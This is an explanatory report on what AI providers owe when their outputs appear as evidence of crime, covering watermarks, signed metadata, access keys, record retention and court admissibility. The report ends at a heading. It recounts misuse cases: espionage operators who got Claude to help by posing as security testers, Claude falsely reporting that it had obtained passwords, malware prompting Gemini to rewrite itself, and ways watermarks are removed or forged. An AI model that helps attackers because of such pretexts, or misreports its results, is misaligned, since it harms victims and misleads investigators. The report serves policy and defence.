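# What AI providers owe when their systems' outputs turn up as evidence of crime

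## How a crime leads back to an AI company

Commercial artificial intelligence (AI) systems write text, draw pictures, imitate voices and produce computer code. Most people use them over the internet. The user sends a request (a prompt) to a company's servers, where a model generates a result (an output) that the servers send back. A *provider* is a company that runs a model as a service in this way and can see some record of its use. Providers include large companies such as OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, as well as small companies that sell cloned voices.

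Fraudsters and spies also use AI services. One scam network based in Cambodia used ChatGPT to make images of forged passports, legal notices and stock-purchase confirmations, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). When material like that turns up in a police file, the provider may be the only company able to identify the account used to make it. Its records are either content data or non-content data. *Content data* is what the user typed or uploaded and what the model returned. *Non-content data* is the user's name, email address and payment details, the internet (IP) addresses from which they connected, and the times of use. What the provider owes the police, victims and the user depends a good deal on how it learned of the crime and which of these records it has.

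### Found outside, or noticed inside

In January 2024, a recorded message imitating President Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's primary election. Pindrop Security, a company that detects voice fraud, analysed the recording and concluded that technology from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, had produced it. After learning of the finding, ElevenLabs traced the recording to a user and suspended the account, according to an unnamed person cited in Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Bans Account Blamed for Biden Audio Deepfakes* (2024).

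On the outside route, somebody who has never seen the provider's records finds a piece of material and works back from a *provenance trace*, which is anything in or around the material that points to the system that made it. The trace might be a watermark (a hidden pattern that the system puts into an output and a detector can read later) or a match between the material and the provider's logs. The provider then tries to link the output to an account. This step is called *account attribution*, and it does not by itself identify a person, since accounts can be shared, stolen or opened under a false name. ElevenLabs had more to go on, because it required a credit card from anyone who wanted to clone a voice. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) could not establish whether the company had passed the card details to the state's investigators.

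Sometimes an outsider finds a link to an AI company but no model output. In July 2025 a Microsoft team was investigating intruders who had been inside a network for several months. It found a backdoor, a hidden program for controlling a machine remotely, with an OpenAI access key written into it. Such a key is a long password that a program presents when it uses a service, and it identifies the account to the provider. According to Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), the intruders left encrypted commands in the account, and the backdoor fetched them, ran them and posted the results back, without ever querying an OpenAI model. Microsoft told OpenAI, which disabled the key and the account.

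Other leads are vaguer than a key or a recording. OpenAI began looking into the Cambodian network after a tip from WhatsApp. Anthropic found an account that was producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group.

The inside route starts with the provider's own monitoring. Software checks requests for signs of misuse, and staff investigate what it flags. Anthropic used both to find the 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, from mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a handful of them. The operators told the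 model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and this deception worked until their sustained activity triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities.

A provider that discovers a crime this way learns much more about the preparation than the result. OpenAI could not work out how much money the Cambodian network had taken, because it had only the scammers' own messages, some of which mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars. The logs can also be wrong. In the espionage case, Claude sometimes reported that it had obtained working passwords when it had not, so an investigator who believed the transcripts would have counted break-ins that never happened.

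Fraud is also harder for a provider to notice than hacking, because much of it consists of ordinary text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than twenty dating apps in which Claude played most of the "people". In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of any companion app, and neither the deception nor the charging scheme was visible in any single conversation. Similarly, a request for an invoice template looks much the same whether or not the person making it plans to forge an invoice.

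### Who holds the records

Four kinds of company can stand behind an output, and they hold very different things.

The *model developer* trains the model and usually also runs it. If the offender signed up directly with the developer, the developer has both content and non-content data until it deletes them.

Often the offender signed up with an *app builder* rather than with the developer. An app builder is a business that sends its own customers' requests to the developer's model through a programming interface. It holds the customers' names and card details, while the developer sees one business account sending many prompts. The developer may not keep even those prompts, because under a *zero data retention* contract it does not store a business customer's prompts and outputs after answering, apart from stated exceptions.

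A *cloud host* rents out computing power and resells access to other companies' models. The customer contracts with the host and pays it, and under some arrangements the developer never receives the prompts. An investigator who goes to the model's developer may therefore be asking the wrong company.

The *publisher of downloadable weights* has no record of how they are used. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, where the publisher sees neither prompts nor accounts. A company that downloads the weights and sells access to the model becomes a provider itself, with its own records. Some offenders seem to value the privacy of running models locally. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that Chinese covert operations emphasise locally run Chinese models of this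 type. Local models also limited what Anthropic could do in Mali, where a consultant had used Claude to build a phone-surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. Banning the consultant's account ended Claude's help with the engineering, but the finished platform ran on local models and kept working.

One crime can leave records with several of these companies. In the dating-app case, Claude held the conversations, another developer's model suggested replies to the real people the studio had hired, an image model made the profile pictures, and the studio's own servers ran on Google's cloud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different models at different stages of their work. In the Microsoft backdoor case, OpenAI's systems carried the intruders' commands in encrypted form, while the key needed to read them was inside the backdoor,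 which Microsoft had. The backdoor also deleted each command after fetching it, so a full reconstruction would have needed both companies' help and a stored copy of the deleted commands.

Resellers and thieves also make it harder to tell who sent a request. Anthropic found that one account, which appeared to belong to a single user, was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers believed that Moonshot's own model was answering. When someone uses a stolen access key, the activity appears under the name of the key's innocent owner. One criminal group spent about three weeks using a key it had taken from a victim.

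### Must, may and ought

People tend to conflate three kinds of duty when they argue about what a provider should have done, so it helps to separate them from the start.

A court order or warrant can require a provider to hand over user data (*compelled disclosure*). A few statutes also require providers to report without being asked. US law, for example, requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they become aware of.

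The law permits other disclosures without requiring them. The Stored Communications Act, the 1986 US statute that sets when service providers may or must disclose users' communications and records, allows a provider to hand over data without a legal order if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. This is called *emergency disclosure*. A provider that chooses not to disclose the data does not violate the Act.

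People also *urge some steps as good practice*, such as warning victims or publishing an account of the misuse so that other companies can recognise it. The law may not require these steps, and may even forbid them. For example, a defrauded firm would like to read the fraudster's chats, and there is a decent moral case for sharing them, but a provider that did so on its own initiative might be breaking privacy law.

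The type of crime determines how investigators can get a provider's records. After a completed fraud, the victim knows what happened and can go to the police, who can seek an order compelling disclosure. The emergency exception does not apply because nobody's life is in danger, so access depends mostly on that order and on whether the records still exist when it arrives. The offender may still be defrauding other people, though. The Cambodian network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, so a provider that learns of one loss has reason to check whether the same account is being used to defraud someone else.

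Victims of ongoing espionage usually do not know about it, so they cannot complain, and the police cannot demand records of a crime that nobody has reported to them. Legal demands therefore do little until someone volunteers information, and the provider may be the one who has it. The backdoor that Microsoft found used the name of each infected machine to label its storage in the OpenAI account, so the account held a partial list of victims. Speed also matters because the theft can continue while nobody speaks up, but closing the account alerts the spies that they have been discovered.

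Threats of violence test a provider's permission to report users to the police. OpenAI contacted the FBI about a Florida user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend, and local police then identified the woman and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation. OpenAI may go to the police when its reviewers see "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", as quoted in TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). Pressure to make such reports mandatory grew after the 2026 shootings at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. OpenAI had earlier banned the attacker's account without telling the police. A threshold written for threats of violence fits the other crimes badly, because a payment that left the bank six weeks ago is not imminent and the copying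 of a ministry's files may never put anyone in physical danger.

### Two invented cases

Two imaginary investigations make the later steps easier to follow.

In the *invoice case*, a European firm receives invoices that appear to come from a regular supplier, with new bank details. Staff then receive a voice message that sounds like the finance director, asking them to pay the invoices quickly. The firm pays €400,000. It discovers the fraud 45 days after the offender made the material, when the real supplier asks for its money. No provider's monitoring has flagged anything. The firm has the invoice files and the recording, but it does not know which systems produced them and has no reason to assume that both came from one company's systems. Some of the logs that could identify the systems may already be gone.

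In the *spyware case*, a security team clearing intruders out of an organisation's network finds spying software that contains an access key for an AI service. The software might carry a key for at least two reasons. It might use the account to leave and collect messages, as the backdoor of 2025 did. Or it might use the model while it runs. Google, for example, has described a malicious program, PROMPTFLUX, that prompts Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code and then saves the new, disguised version. Either way, the investigators have a much better start than the defrauded firm, because the key leads straight to one account at one provider.

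The account's owner is still unknown. SentinelOne's *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild* describes a year-long search of VirusTotal, a large public collection of suspicious files, that found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different AI access keys. Most were innocent leaks and only some belonged to malware, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. In the spyware case, the spies might have bought the key under a false name or stolen it from a company that still uses it every day. Revoking it could cripple the spyware in every network it has reached, but it could also cut off a customer who has done nothing wrong.

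## Tracing an output to a system and an account

The defrauded firm in the invoice case has the invoice files and the voice message to examine. Either might carry a mark that an AI system added when it made the file. Investigators can use a mark to identify the company whose system made the file, but usually not the customer, because the marks now in use generally leave out customers' identities. To identify the account, investigators need either the provider's records or something that belongs to a single account, such as the access key in the spyware case.

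### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the output itself. In pictures and recordings, the system changes the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice. Text can't be altered this way, so the system adjusts the model's choice of words instead. A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. OpenAI explains that its textGrain system prepares several altered sets of these probabilities. Each set favours different tokens, but together they average out to the original. A secret key determines which set the model uses, and the model then picks a token at random, as usual. Anyone with the key can check whether a text contains the favoured tokens more often than chance would explain.

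Google's SynthID watermarks text by choosing each token through a knockout tournament. A secret key determines a series of scores for each candidate token, and higher-scoring tokens tend to win. The detector combines the scores of all the tokens in a passage and compares the result with a threshold.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer passages. Suppose, as a simplification, that ordinary text agrees with the key at half of its tokens and watermarked text at 60% of them. To flag no more than 1% of ordinary 200-token passages, the threshold must be 117 agreements, which a watermarked passage reaches about 69% of the time. For 400-token passages, the threshold is 224, which a watermarked passage reaches about 95% of the time.

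OpenAI's own tests show the same pattern. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026). It did much worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to word an answer. Across the 24 official EU languages, detection ranged from 69.0% for Spanish to 42.2% for Romanian before OpenAI strengthened the watermark in the languages where detection was weaker. These figures are all for a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages.

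Several of Google's competitors now use its SynthID watermark for pictures and sound. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. ElevenLabs adopted SynthID in June 2026 (Sood, 2026, *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID*). Since 7 October 2026, anyone has been able to upload a picture, video or recording to Google's detector. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the detector reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao services, with Apple to follow.

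Providers restrict access to their text detectors more, because short or edited text produces more errors. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists law enforcement among the organisations that can apply to use the company's detector. OpenAI accepts applications from research and academic institutions and says other uses are outside the programme. That appears to conflict with the EU code of practice OpenAI has signed, which includes police among the expert users who must get access. OpenAI may still run checks for the police on request.

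In the invoice case, the voice message is the better lead. An invoice contains few words, and the EU code does not require a watermark in text shorter than 200 tokens. If the offender used ChatGPT outside the EU, the text would have no watermark, since OpenAI adds one by default only for users in the EU. The recording, however, would carry an audio watermark if it came from OpenAI or, since the summer of 2026, from ElevenLabs. OpenAI gets its best results from clips of 10 to 60 seconds.

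A detected watermark shows that a system processed the material, but not that the system wrote it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that text can carry Claude's mark even if someone used Claude only to proofread, format or translate it. The real supplier's invoices might therefore carry the same mark as the forged ones.

### Signed metadata

Metadata is information attached to a file but not part of its picture or text. The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). AI companies use it, as do camera makers and news organisations.

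When an AI system makes a file, it attaches a record of which tool made the file and when. The provider signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the record since. An outsider can therefore rely on a valid signature without trusting the person who supplied the file.

A successful check gives more detail than a watermark. In the example in OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, the check returns the issuing company, the model and the time of generation to the second. The guide warns users not to infer an account or an individual creator from the result. But a provider that still has its logs could use the time to greatly narrow its search for the account.

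Metadata is easily lost. A screenshot has none of the original file's metadata, and many websites strip it from uploads, so providers also add a watermark where they can. PDFs exported from OpenAI's tools have signed metadata but no file watermark. If the offender printed the invoices and scanned them, nothing in the scanned file itself would link it to OpenAI.

### Could a watermark identify the customer?

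A provider could give every user a different watermark. *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (2024) describes how this would work. The provider assigns each user a code of zeros and ones and embeds it in everything the user generates. To trace a file, the provider extracts the code and compares it with every user's code. If at least one is similar enough, the provider concludes that its system made the file and attributes it to the user with the most similar code.

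The provider cannot require a perfect match, because cropping or compressing a file changes some of the bits in the code. It has to choose a threshold, and a low one will include people who match by accident.

If codes are random, an innocent user's code agrees with the extracted one at each position with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. For a code of n bits there are 2^n equally likely patterns of agreement and disagreement. In C(n,i) of them, exactly i bits agree. Adding these up from the threshold k to n gives the chance that one innocent user matches, and multiplying by the number of users, N, gives the expected number who do:

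expected innocent matches = N × [C(n,k) + C(n,k+1) + … + C(n,n)] / 2^n

For a service with 100 million users and 64-bit codes, the results are:

| Matching bits required | Wrong bits allowed | Expected innocent matches |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 6 | 0.00045 |
| 56 | 8 | 0.028 |
| 54 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 52 | 12 | 23 |
| 50 | 14 | 350 |
| 48 | 16 | 3,900 |

At 58 bits, a match is strong evidence. At 54, a file unrelated to the service has about a 63% chance of matching at least one customer. At 48, the provider would get a list of thousands of people, and the real user, if there was one, might not be at the top.

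A strict threshold misses many edited files. Suppose editing flips each bit with a probability of one in ten. The right user's code then reaches 58 matching bits only about 54% of the time, so the provider fails to recognise nearly half of its own system's edited files. With a threshold of 48 it recognises almost all of them, but each comes with about 3,900 innocent matches, so the provider is less certain who made the file.

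Lengthening the code to 128 bits, while still allowing a quarter of the bits to be wrong, reduces the expected number of innocent matches from 3,900 to about 0.6. But a longer code is harder to hide, especially in a short text. The calculation also assumes that nobody tampers with the watermarks. If someone copies another customer's watermark into a file, the file will closely match that customer's code and be attributed to the wrong customer.

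OpenAI's marks avoid this problem because they contain no details about the user, organisation or prompt. One argument for leaving those details out is privacy. A watermark with a user number would link a customer to everything they made, including a leaked memo that a whistleblower had asked a chatbot to tidy up.

### Errors, removal and forgery

The reliability of a positive result depends partly on why somebody tested the text. Suppose a bank runs 10,000 letters through a detector that catches 80% of watermarked texts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 100 of the letters are watermarked, the detector will flag 80 of them along with 99 letters without watermarks, so more than half of the flagged letters are false alarms. A positive result is much more likely to be correct for a single letter that investigators already had good reason to suspect. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI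 raised the problem of false alarms at large volume in 2024, when it was holding back an earlier text watermark.

Offenders can also remove watermarks, and removing them from text takes hardly any skill. Rijo reports that changing a quarter of the words cut detection of OpenAI's watermark to 17%. Translation has a similar effect.

Removing a watermark from a picture takes more work, but researchers have managed it repeatedly. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2025) attacked a range of image watermarks without access to the detectors. Afterwards, even the most resistant scheme was detectable in only 43% of images. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues won a removal contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, and in 2025 they reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with little loss of image quality. Neither result measures the current version of SynthID, but EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting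 Union publication, notes that tools advertised as removing it are in circulation.

Forgery matters more to an innocent person. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024), Jovanović, Staab and Vechev learned enough about a watermark from a model's output to imitate it. Their forgeries and removals succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, for under $50. Vechev is now one of the outside researchers examining textGrain with OpenAI. In 2025, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues showed that an attacker could forge some types of image watermark after seeing a single marked image. Such methods could make a genuine photograph test as AI-generated, or make another company's output look like it came from OpenAI. Signed metadata is much harder to forge, as long as the provider keeps its private key secret.

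If a detector finds no mark, that proves little. The file may come from an older model or from a company whose marks the detector cannot read, or someone may have edited the mark away. Many models that people run on their own machines add no mark.

The test results give a rough idea of how little a negative result should change an investigator's mind if the offender edited the text. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a 200-token letter came from a watermarked model. A negative result lowers that chance to about 17% if nobody has edited the letter, but only to about 46% if the offender changed a quarter of the words.

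### Recognising a system without its mark

Different AI systems leave different statistical patterns in their output, even without a watermark. A *classifier* is a program trained on examples to recognise these patterns. Some providers build classifiers for their own output, and outside companies build them for many systems at once.

Classifiers have a poor record with text. OpenAI released one in January 2023 that caught only 26% of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. It withdrew the tool later that year, according to Information Age. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) still treats this kind of detection as too immature to meet the law's requirements. It makes such detection optional and lets providers restrict the results to expert users.

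Tracing has worked better for audio, and the fake Biden message is the best-known example. The calls reached thousands of New Hampshire voters on 21 January 2024, two days before the primary. Pindrop cut the recording into 155 quarter-second pieces and compared them with the output of 122 speech-generating systems. It put the likelihood at more than 99% that the voice came from ElevenLabs or from a system with similar components. The second possibility matters because a classifier may be unable to distinguish two products built from the same parts. Wired ran the recording through ElevenLabs' own public classifier, which gave an 84% likelihood that it came from ElevenLabs.

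Pindrop's analysis identified only the company, ElevenLabs, which then found the account in its own records. Meanwhile, investigators traced the phone calls back through the telephone network to a Texas firm called Life Corporation. New Hampshire's attorney general named the firm on 6 February.

The person behind the calls was identified because Paul Carpenter, a magician in New Orleans, told NBC News later that month that a political consultant had paid him $150 to make the recording. Steve Kramer, who had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals for the nomination, soon admitted that he was the consultant. A perfect trace from the recording to the person who generated it would have led to Carpenter, and investigators would still have needed him to name Kramer. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges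 in June 2025. He had not denied arranging the calls, so the jury never had to decide whether Pindrop's analysis was reliable.

### Access keys and stored outputs

An access key gives investigators a much more direct way to trace the account. Anyone who takes a malicious program apart can read a key written into it, and some companies' keys begin with recognisable characters. Only the provider can look up which account the key belongs to, but the lookup is exact, whereas watermark detection is probabilistic.

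SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft found in July 2025, shows how much an API key can reveal. The intruders passed their commands through OpenAI's Assistants interface, a service that let developers build chatbots and store instructions and files for them. Short labels in the account signaled when the backdoor should wait, when a command was ready, and when there was a result for the intruders to collect. To anyone watching the network, this would have looked much like an ordinary program using OpenAI.

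Microsoft and OpenAI investigated the account together. The intruders had never asked a model for anything, so there was no output to test for a watermark or compare with OpenAI's logs, and the key was the only link to the account. OpenAI's connection records could be especially useful here, because the intruders had to connect to the account themselves to leave commands for the infected machines. Neither company has publicly named the intruders. A key identifies an account with certainty, but, as in the spyware case, it may have been stolen from the account holder.

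The invoice case has no key, so account attribution would depend on finding the invoices or the recording among the provider's stored outputs. The simplest method uses a *hash*, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Identical files have identical hashes, so the provider can compare the hash of the evidence with those of stored outputs without anyone looking at the content. But changing even one pixel of a picture completely changes its hash. For edited pictures and recordings, the provider needs a *fingerprint*, which is similar for similar files. As with codes that have wrong bits, allowing a looser match finds more edited files but also more unrelated ones.

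When the output is text, a provider can search for distinctive phrases from it. An invoice's stock wording is useless for this, since thousands of customers may have received almost the same template. A misspelt company name or the fraudulent bank details would work much better, provided the offender did not add them afterwards.

A match can also lead to the wrong person. Suppose an employee of the defrauded firm pasted the suspicious invoice into a chatbot and asked whether it was genuine. If the search covers prompts as well as outputs, it will find the employee's account, perhaps before the offender's. The provider has to check whether the text was in a prompt or an output, and whether the conversation took place before or after the fraud.

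Only the provider can run such a search, and only while it still has the outputs. It may keep them for less than the 45 days that passed in the invoice case. A court may also lack the power to order a search through everybody's conversations.

### Marking laws and the user's identity

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026).

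The voluntary code of practice sets out a way to comply, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. Signatories generally use both signed metadata and a watermark, but free-form text needs only the watermark because it cannot carry metadata. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that an investigator with an unexplained recording will not have to try each company's tool in turn.

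Article 50 does not require a mark to identify the user, and Bontcheva and colleagues discourage marks that do. They encourage providers to record the system's name, the company and the time, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. Personal details included at a user's request, or because they are strictly necessary, must comply with data protection law and should be kept separate from the AI label. Keeping a log of outputs for matching is optional, and the code expressly creates no general commitment to store prompts. A provider can therefore meet all its marking duties and still be unable to identify the customer who made a file.

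California's AI Transparency Act also began to apply on 2 August 2026, after the legislature postponed it from January. The Act covers providers of publicly available systems with more than a million monthly users, and it applies to images, video and audio but not text. Providers must embed a hidden mark that includes their name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer the public a free detection tool.

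California is stricter than the EU about what the public can see of a user's identity. The free tool must not reveal "personal provenance data", which is provenance information that someone could reasonably link to a particular user. The unique identifier is assigned to the piece of content and does not have to lead to a person. But if a provider chose to store each identifier with the account that generated the content, it could look up the account when served with a valid legal order. The Act neither requires such records nor clearly prohibits them.

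CEPA, a Washington policy institute, notes that the United States has no federal requirement to mark AI outputs, although several states have passed their own laws. An offender can therefore use a small provider that these laws do not cover and produce material with no mark.

### Using a trace in court

Investigators can act on a weak lead, but a party offering an item as evidence in a US federal court must *authenticate* it. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, this means producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims. For the result of an automated process, the party can do this by describing the process and showing that it produces accurate results.

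In the invoice case, prosecutors would first have to show that the recording they tested was the one the firm received. The EU code helps because it requires detectors to offer a downloadable, digitally signed result that includes the time of the test and a hash of the file. Anyone can then confirm that the file in court is the one the detector tested. The signature shows only that the detector produced the result, which may still be wrong.

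An expert witness usually testifies about the detector's accuracy. Rule 702 requires the court to find it more likely than not that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed and accepted it, and its known or potential error rate.

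The error rate is the hardest part to establish for AI traces. OpenAI's 80% detection rate comes from clean passages of known length, but a forged letter may have gone through a translation tool and two rounds of editing. A false-positive rate also holds only if nobody is trying to fool the detector. The prosecution would need tests on material that resembles the evidence, and an expert who can explain how likely a forged mark is.

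The defence will want to run its own tests, but the provider has good reason to keep its watermark key secret, since anyone who has the key can forge marks. The court can address this by ordering access under confidentiality rules or appointing an independent expert. An access key or a log match is easier to explain to a jury than a watermark. An employee can describe how the company keeps its records, and Rule 902 often allows a written certificate in place of live testimony on authenticity.

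A party might also try to offer a detector's result without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would hold machine-generated evidence offered this way to the reliability standard of Rule 702, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. Some critics worry that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts, because it gives them a way to get machine evidence admitted without one. The rule is not in force and, on the normal timetable, could not take effect before December 2027, so judges have to rely on the existing rules until then.

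The European firm's case would probably go to a court with fewer formal rules about what evidence it may consider. Judges in most of continental Europe weigh evidence freely, often with the help of a court-appointed expert. That expert would still have to say how often the detector is wrong.

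## What records are kept, and for how long

When the firm discovers the fraud on day 45, the provider may still have the forged invoice in its logs, depending on which product the offender used and whether anything in the conversation had triggered a safety alert.

### What a provider can store

A single conversation can leave several kinds of record. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers Google's consumer chatbot, Google collects prompts and any uploaded files, the text, pictures and audio the model generates, and the intermediate steps it takes to produce them. Google also collects non-content data such as the IP address, device and browser type, and details of any paid subscription.

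Checks for misuse create more records. Classifiers score conversations, and a provider may keep the score long after deleting the conversation. An employee who reviews a flagged conversation may also write notes and record a decision about the account. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), the company also keeps a tamper-proof log of each time a reviewer opens a stored conversation with one of its newest models. The companies publish retention periods for conversations, but generally not for reviewers' notes.

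Account records tend to last longer. According to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, the company removes a user's phone number 30 days after the user permanently deletes the account, unless it had disabled the account for a violation. Google keeps some data until the user deletes the whole Google account, and may keep other data longer to prevent fraud or for its financial records.

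On day 45, then, a provider will probably still know who its customers are, but it may no longer be able to tell which of them made the invoice.

### The periods compared

The table below compares standard retention periods. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the figures for ChatGPT, and its *Your data* gives those for its programming interface. For Claude, the consumer figures are from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the business figures are from its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The Gemini figures come from the privacy notice as it stood in August 2026, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. The last column covers Bedrock, a service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells many developers' models. Its terms are in AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse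 detection*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | No consumer chats |
| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 3 years if a human reviewed them | No consumer chats |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days on business plans | 72 hours | No consumer chats |
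| Business interface | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some stored items until the customer deletes them | Up to 30 days | 55 days through the Gemini API | Depends on the model; nothing for older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 |
| Flagged content | No fixed period; can exceed 30 days for security or to prevent harm | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Google Cloud: prompts up to 90 days | OpenAI models: up to 30 days |
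| Zero data retention | With OpenAI's approval | By agreement | On Google Cloud, if the customer turns off certain features | By a setting, if the model allows it |
| Main exceptions to zero retention | Suspected child abuse images; features that need storage; investigations of severe risks | Newest models by default; legal duties; enforcement against misuse | Caches up to 24 hours; Google Search queries up to 3 days; Google Maps data 30 days | Suspected child abuse images; newest Claude models by default |

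Most of these periods are upper limits, so a provider that promises to delete something within 30 days may do so sooner. Deleting a chat can also leave useful evidence behind. If a ChatGPT user has separately saved a file, such as a finished invoice, to the service's library, deleting the conversation does not delete the file. OpenAI's speech interface has a 30-day abuse log, but a custom voice stored in an account remains until the customer deletes it. An offender who cloned the finance director's voice might leave the clone in the account after the recordings are gone.

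Zero data retention covers only content, with some exceptions. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, it can notify a customer in writing that it will keep and review flagged content from particular models. Features such as stored files and batch jobs also hold data because they cannot work otherwise. On Google Cloud, using an OpenAI model with zero retention still generates billing records and token counts. A provider with this kind of contract can usually identify the business that pays the bill, but has none of the text that would connect that business to a particular invoice.

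### Special terms for the newest models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required content from its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models as Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. An investigator can count on the content being available for that period unless the customer has an exemption. Eligible businesses can get a temporary exemption for their own internal applications. On Bedrock, the exemption runs until 31 December 2026.

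The company holding this data has also changed. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to let Amazon send their Fable 5 prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS now keeps the content for up to 30 days, carries out any human review, and does not share it with Anthropic. It is less clear who holds the data on Google's cloud. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic describes the retained data as staying with Google, so an investigator would be wise to ask both companies.

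Google keeps prompts and responses from a cybersecurity version of its Gemini 4 Argon model in the customer's environment for up to 30 days. OpenAI has not made retention a general condition of using its newest models directly. But if a business uses OpenAI's flagship models through Google Cloud, Google logs everything for up to 30 days unless OpenAI approves an exemption.

### The invoice case on day 45

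These terms give very different results for the defrauded firm.

| How the offender made the invoice | Content on day 45 | If a safety system had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Claude, saved chat | Still there | Still there |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat or chat deleted on day 1 | Gone | Possibly there |
| Claude, chat deleted on day 1 | Gone | Probably there |
| Gemini app, default settings | Still there | Still there |
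| Gemini app, temporary chat | Gone since day 3 | Possibly there |
| OpenAI's programming interface | Gone from abuse logs | Possibly there |
| Anthropic's programming interface | Gone | Probably there |
| Gemini's programming interface | There until day 55 | There until at least day 55 |
| Bedrock, with an OpenAI or Claude Fable model | Gone from abuse logs | Gone from abuse logs |
| Any of them, with zero data retention | Never stored | Usually never stored |

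The firm has the best chance of tracing an offender who used an ordinary consumer account and never deleted the chat. Someone who deleted it on day 20 might also be traceable, because OpenAI and Anthropic can take up to 30 days to complete a deletion. Some copies are kept much longer but don't help identify the user. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, but it disconnects them from the user's account before service providers see them. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if a user allows training on them.

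An earlier flag affects retention most at Anthropic. If a classifier had flagged the offender's drafts of payment-redirection letters, Anthropic could keep the conversation for two years and the safety score for seven. The score alone would show that the conversation was rated a likely violation, but not what the user wrote. On Google Cloud, a flag may preserve only the prompts. If the offender asked for a plain invoice template and typed in the bank details later, the prompt would not match the finished document.

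In the invoice case, though, nobody flagged anything. Keeping flagged content longer helps least with this kind of fraud, because it looks much like ordinary business.

In the spyware case, the SesameOp intruders used OpenAI's Assistants interface. Under OpenAI's rules, messages stored there remain until the customer deletes them, and OpenAI then keeps them for another 30 days. SesameOp deleted its commands as it went, so OpenAI might have had roughly the last month of commands from an intrusion that had gone on for several months.

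### What the law requires providers to keep

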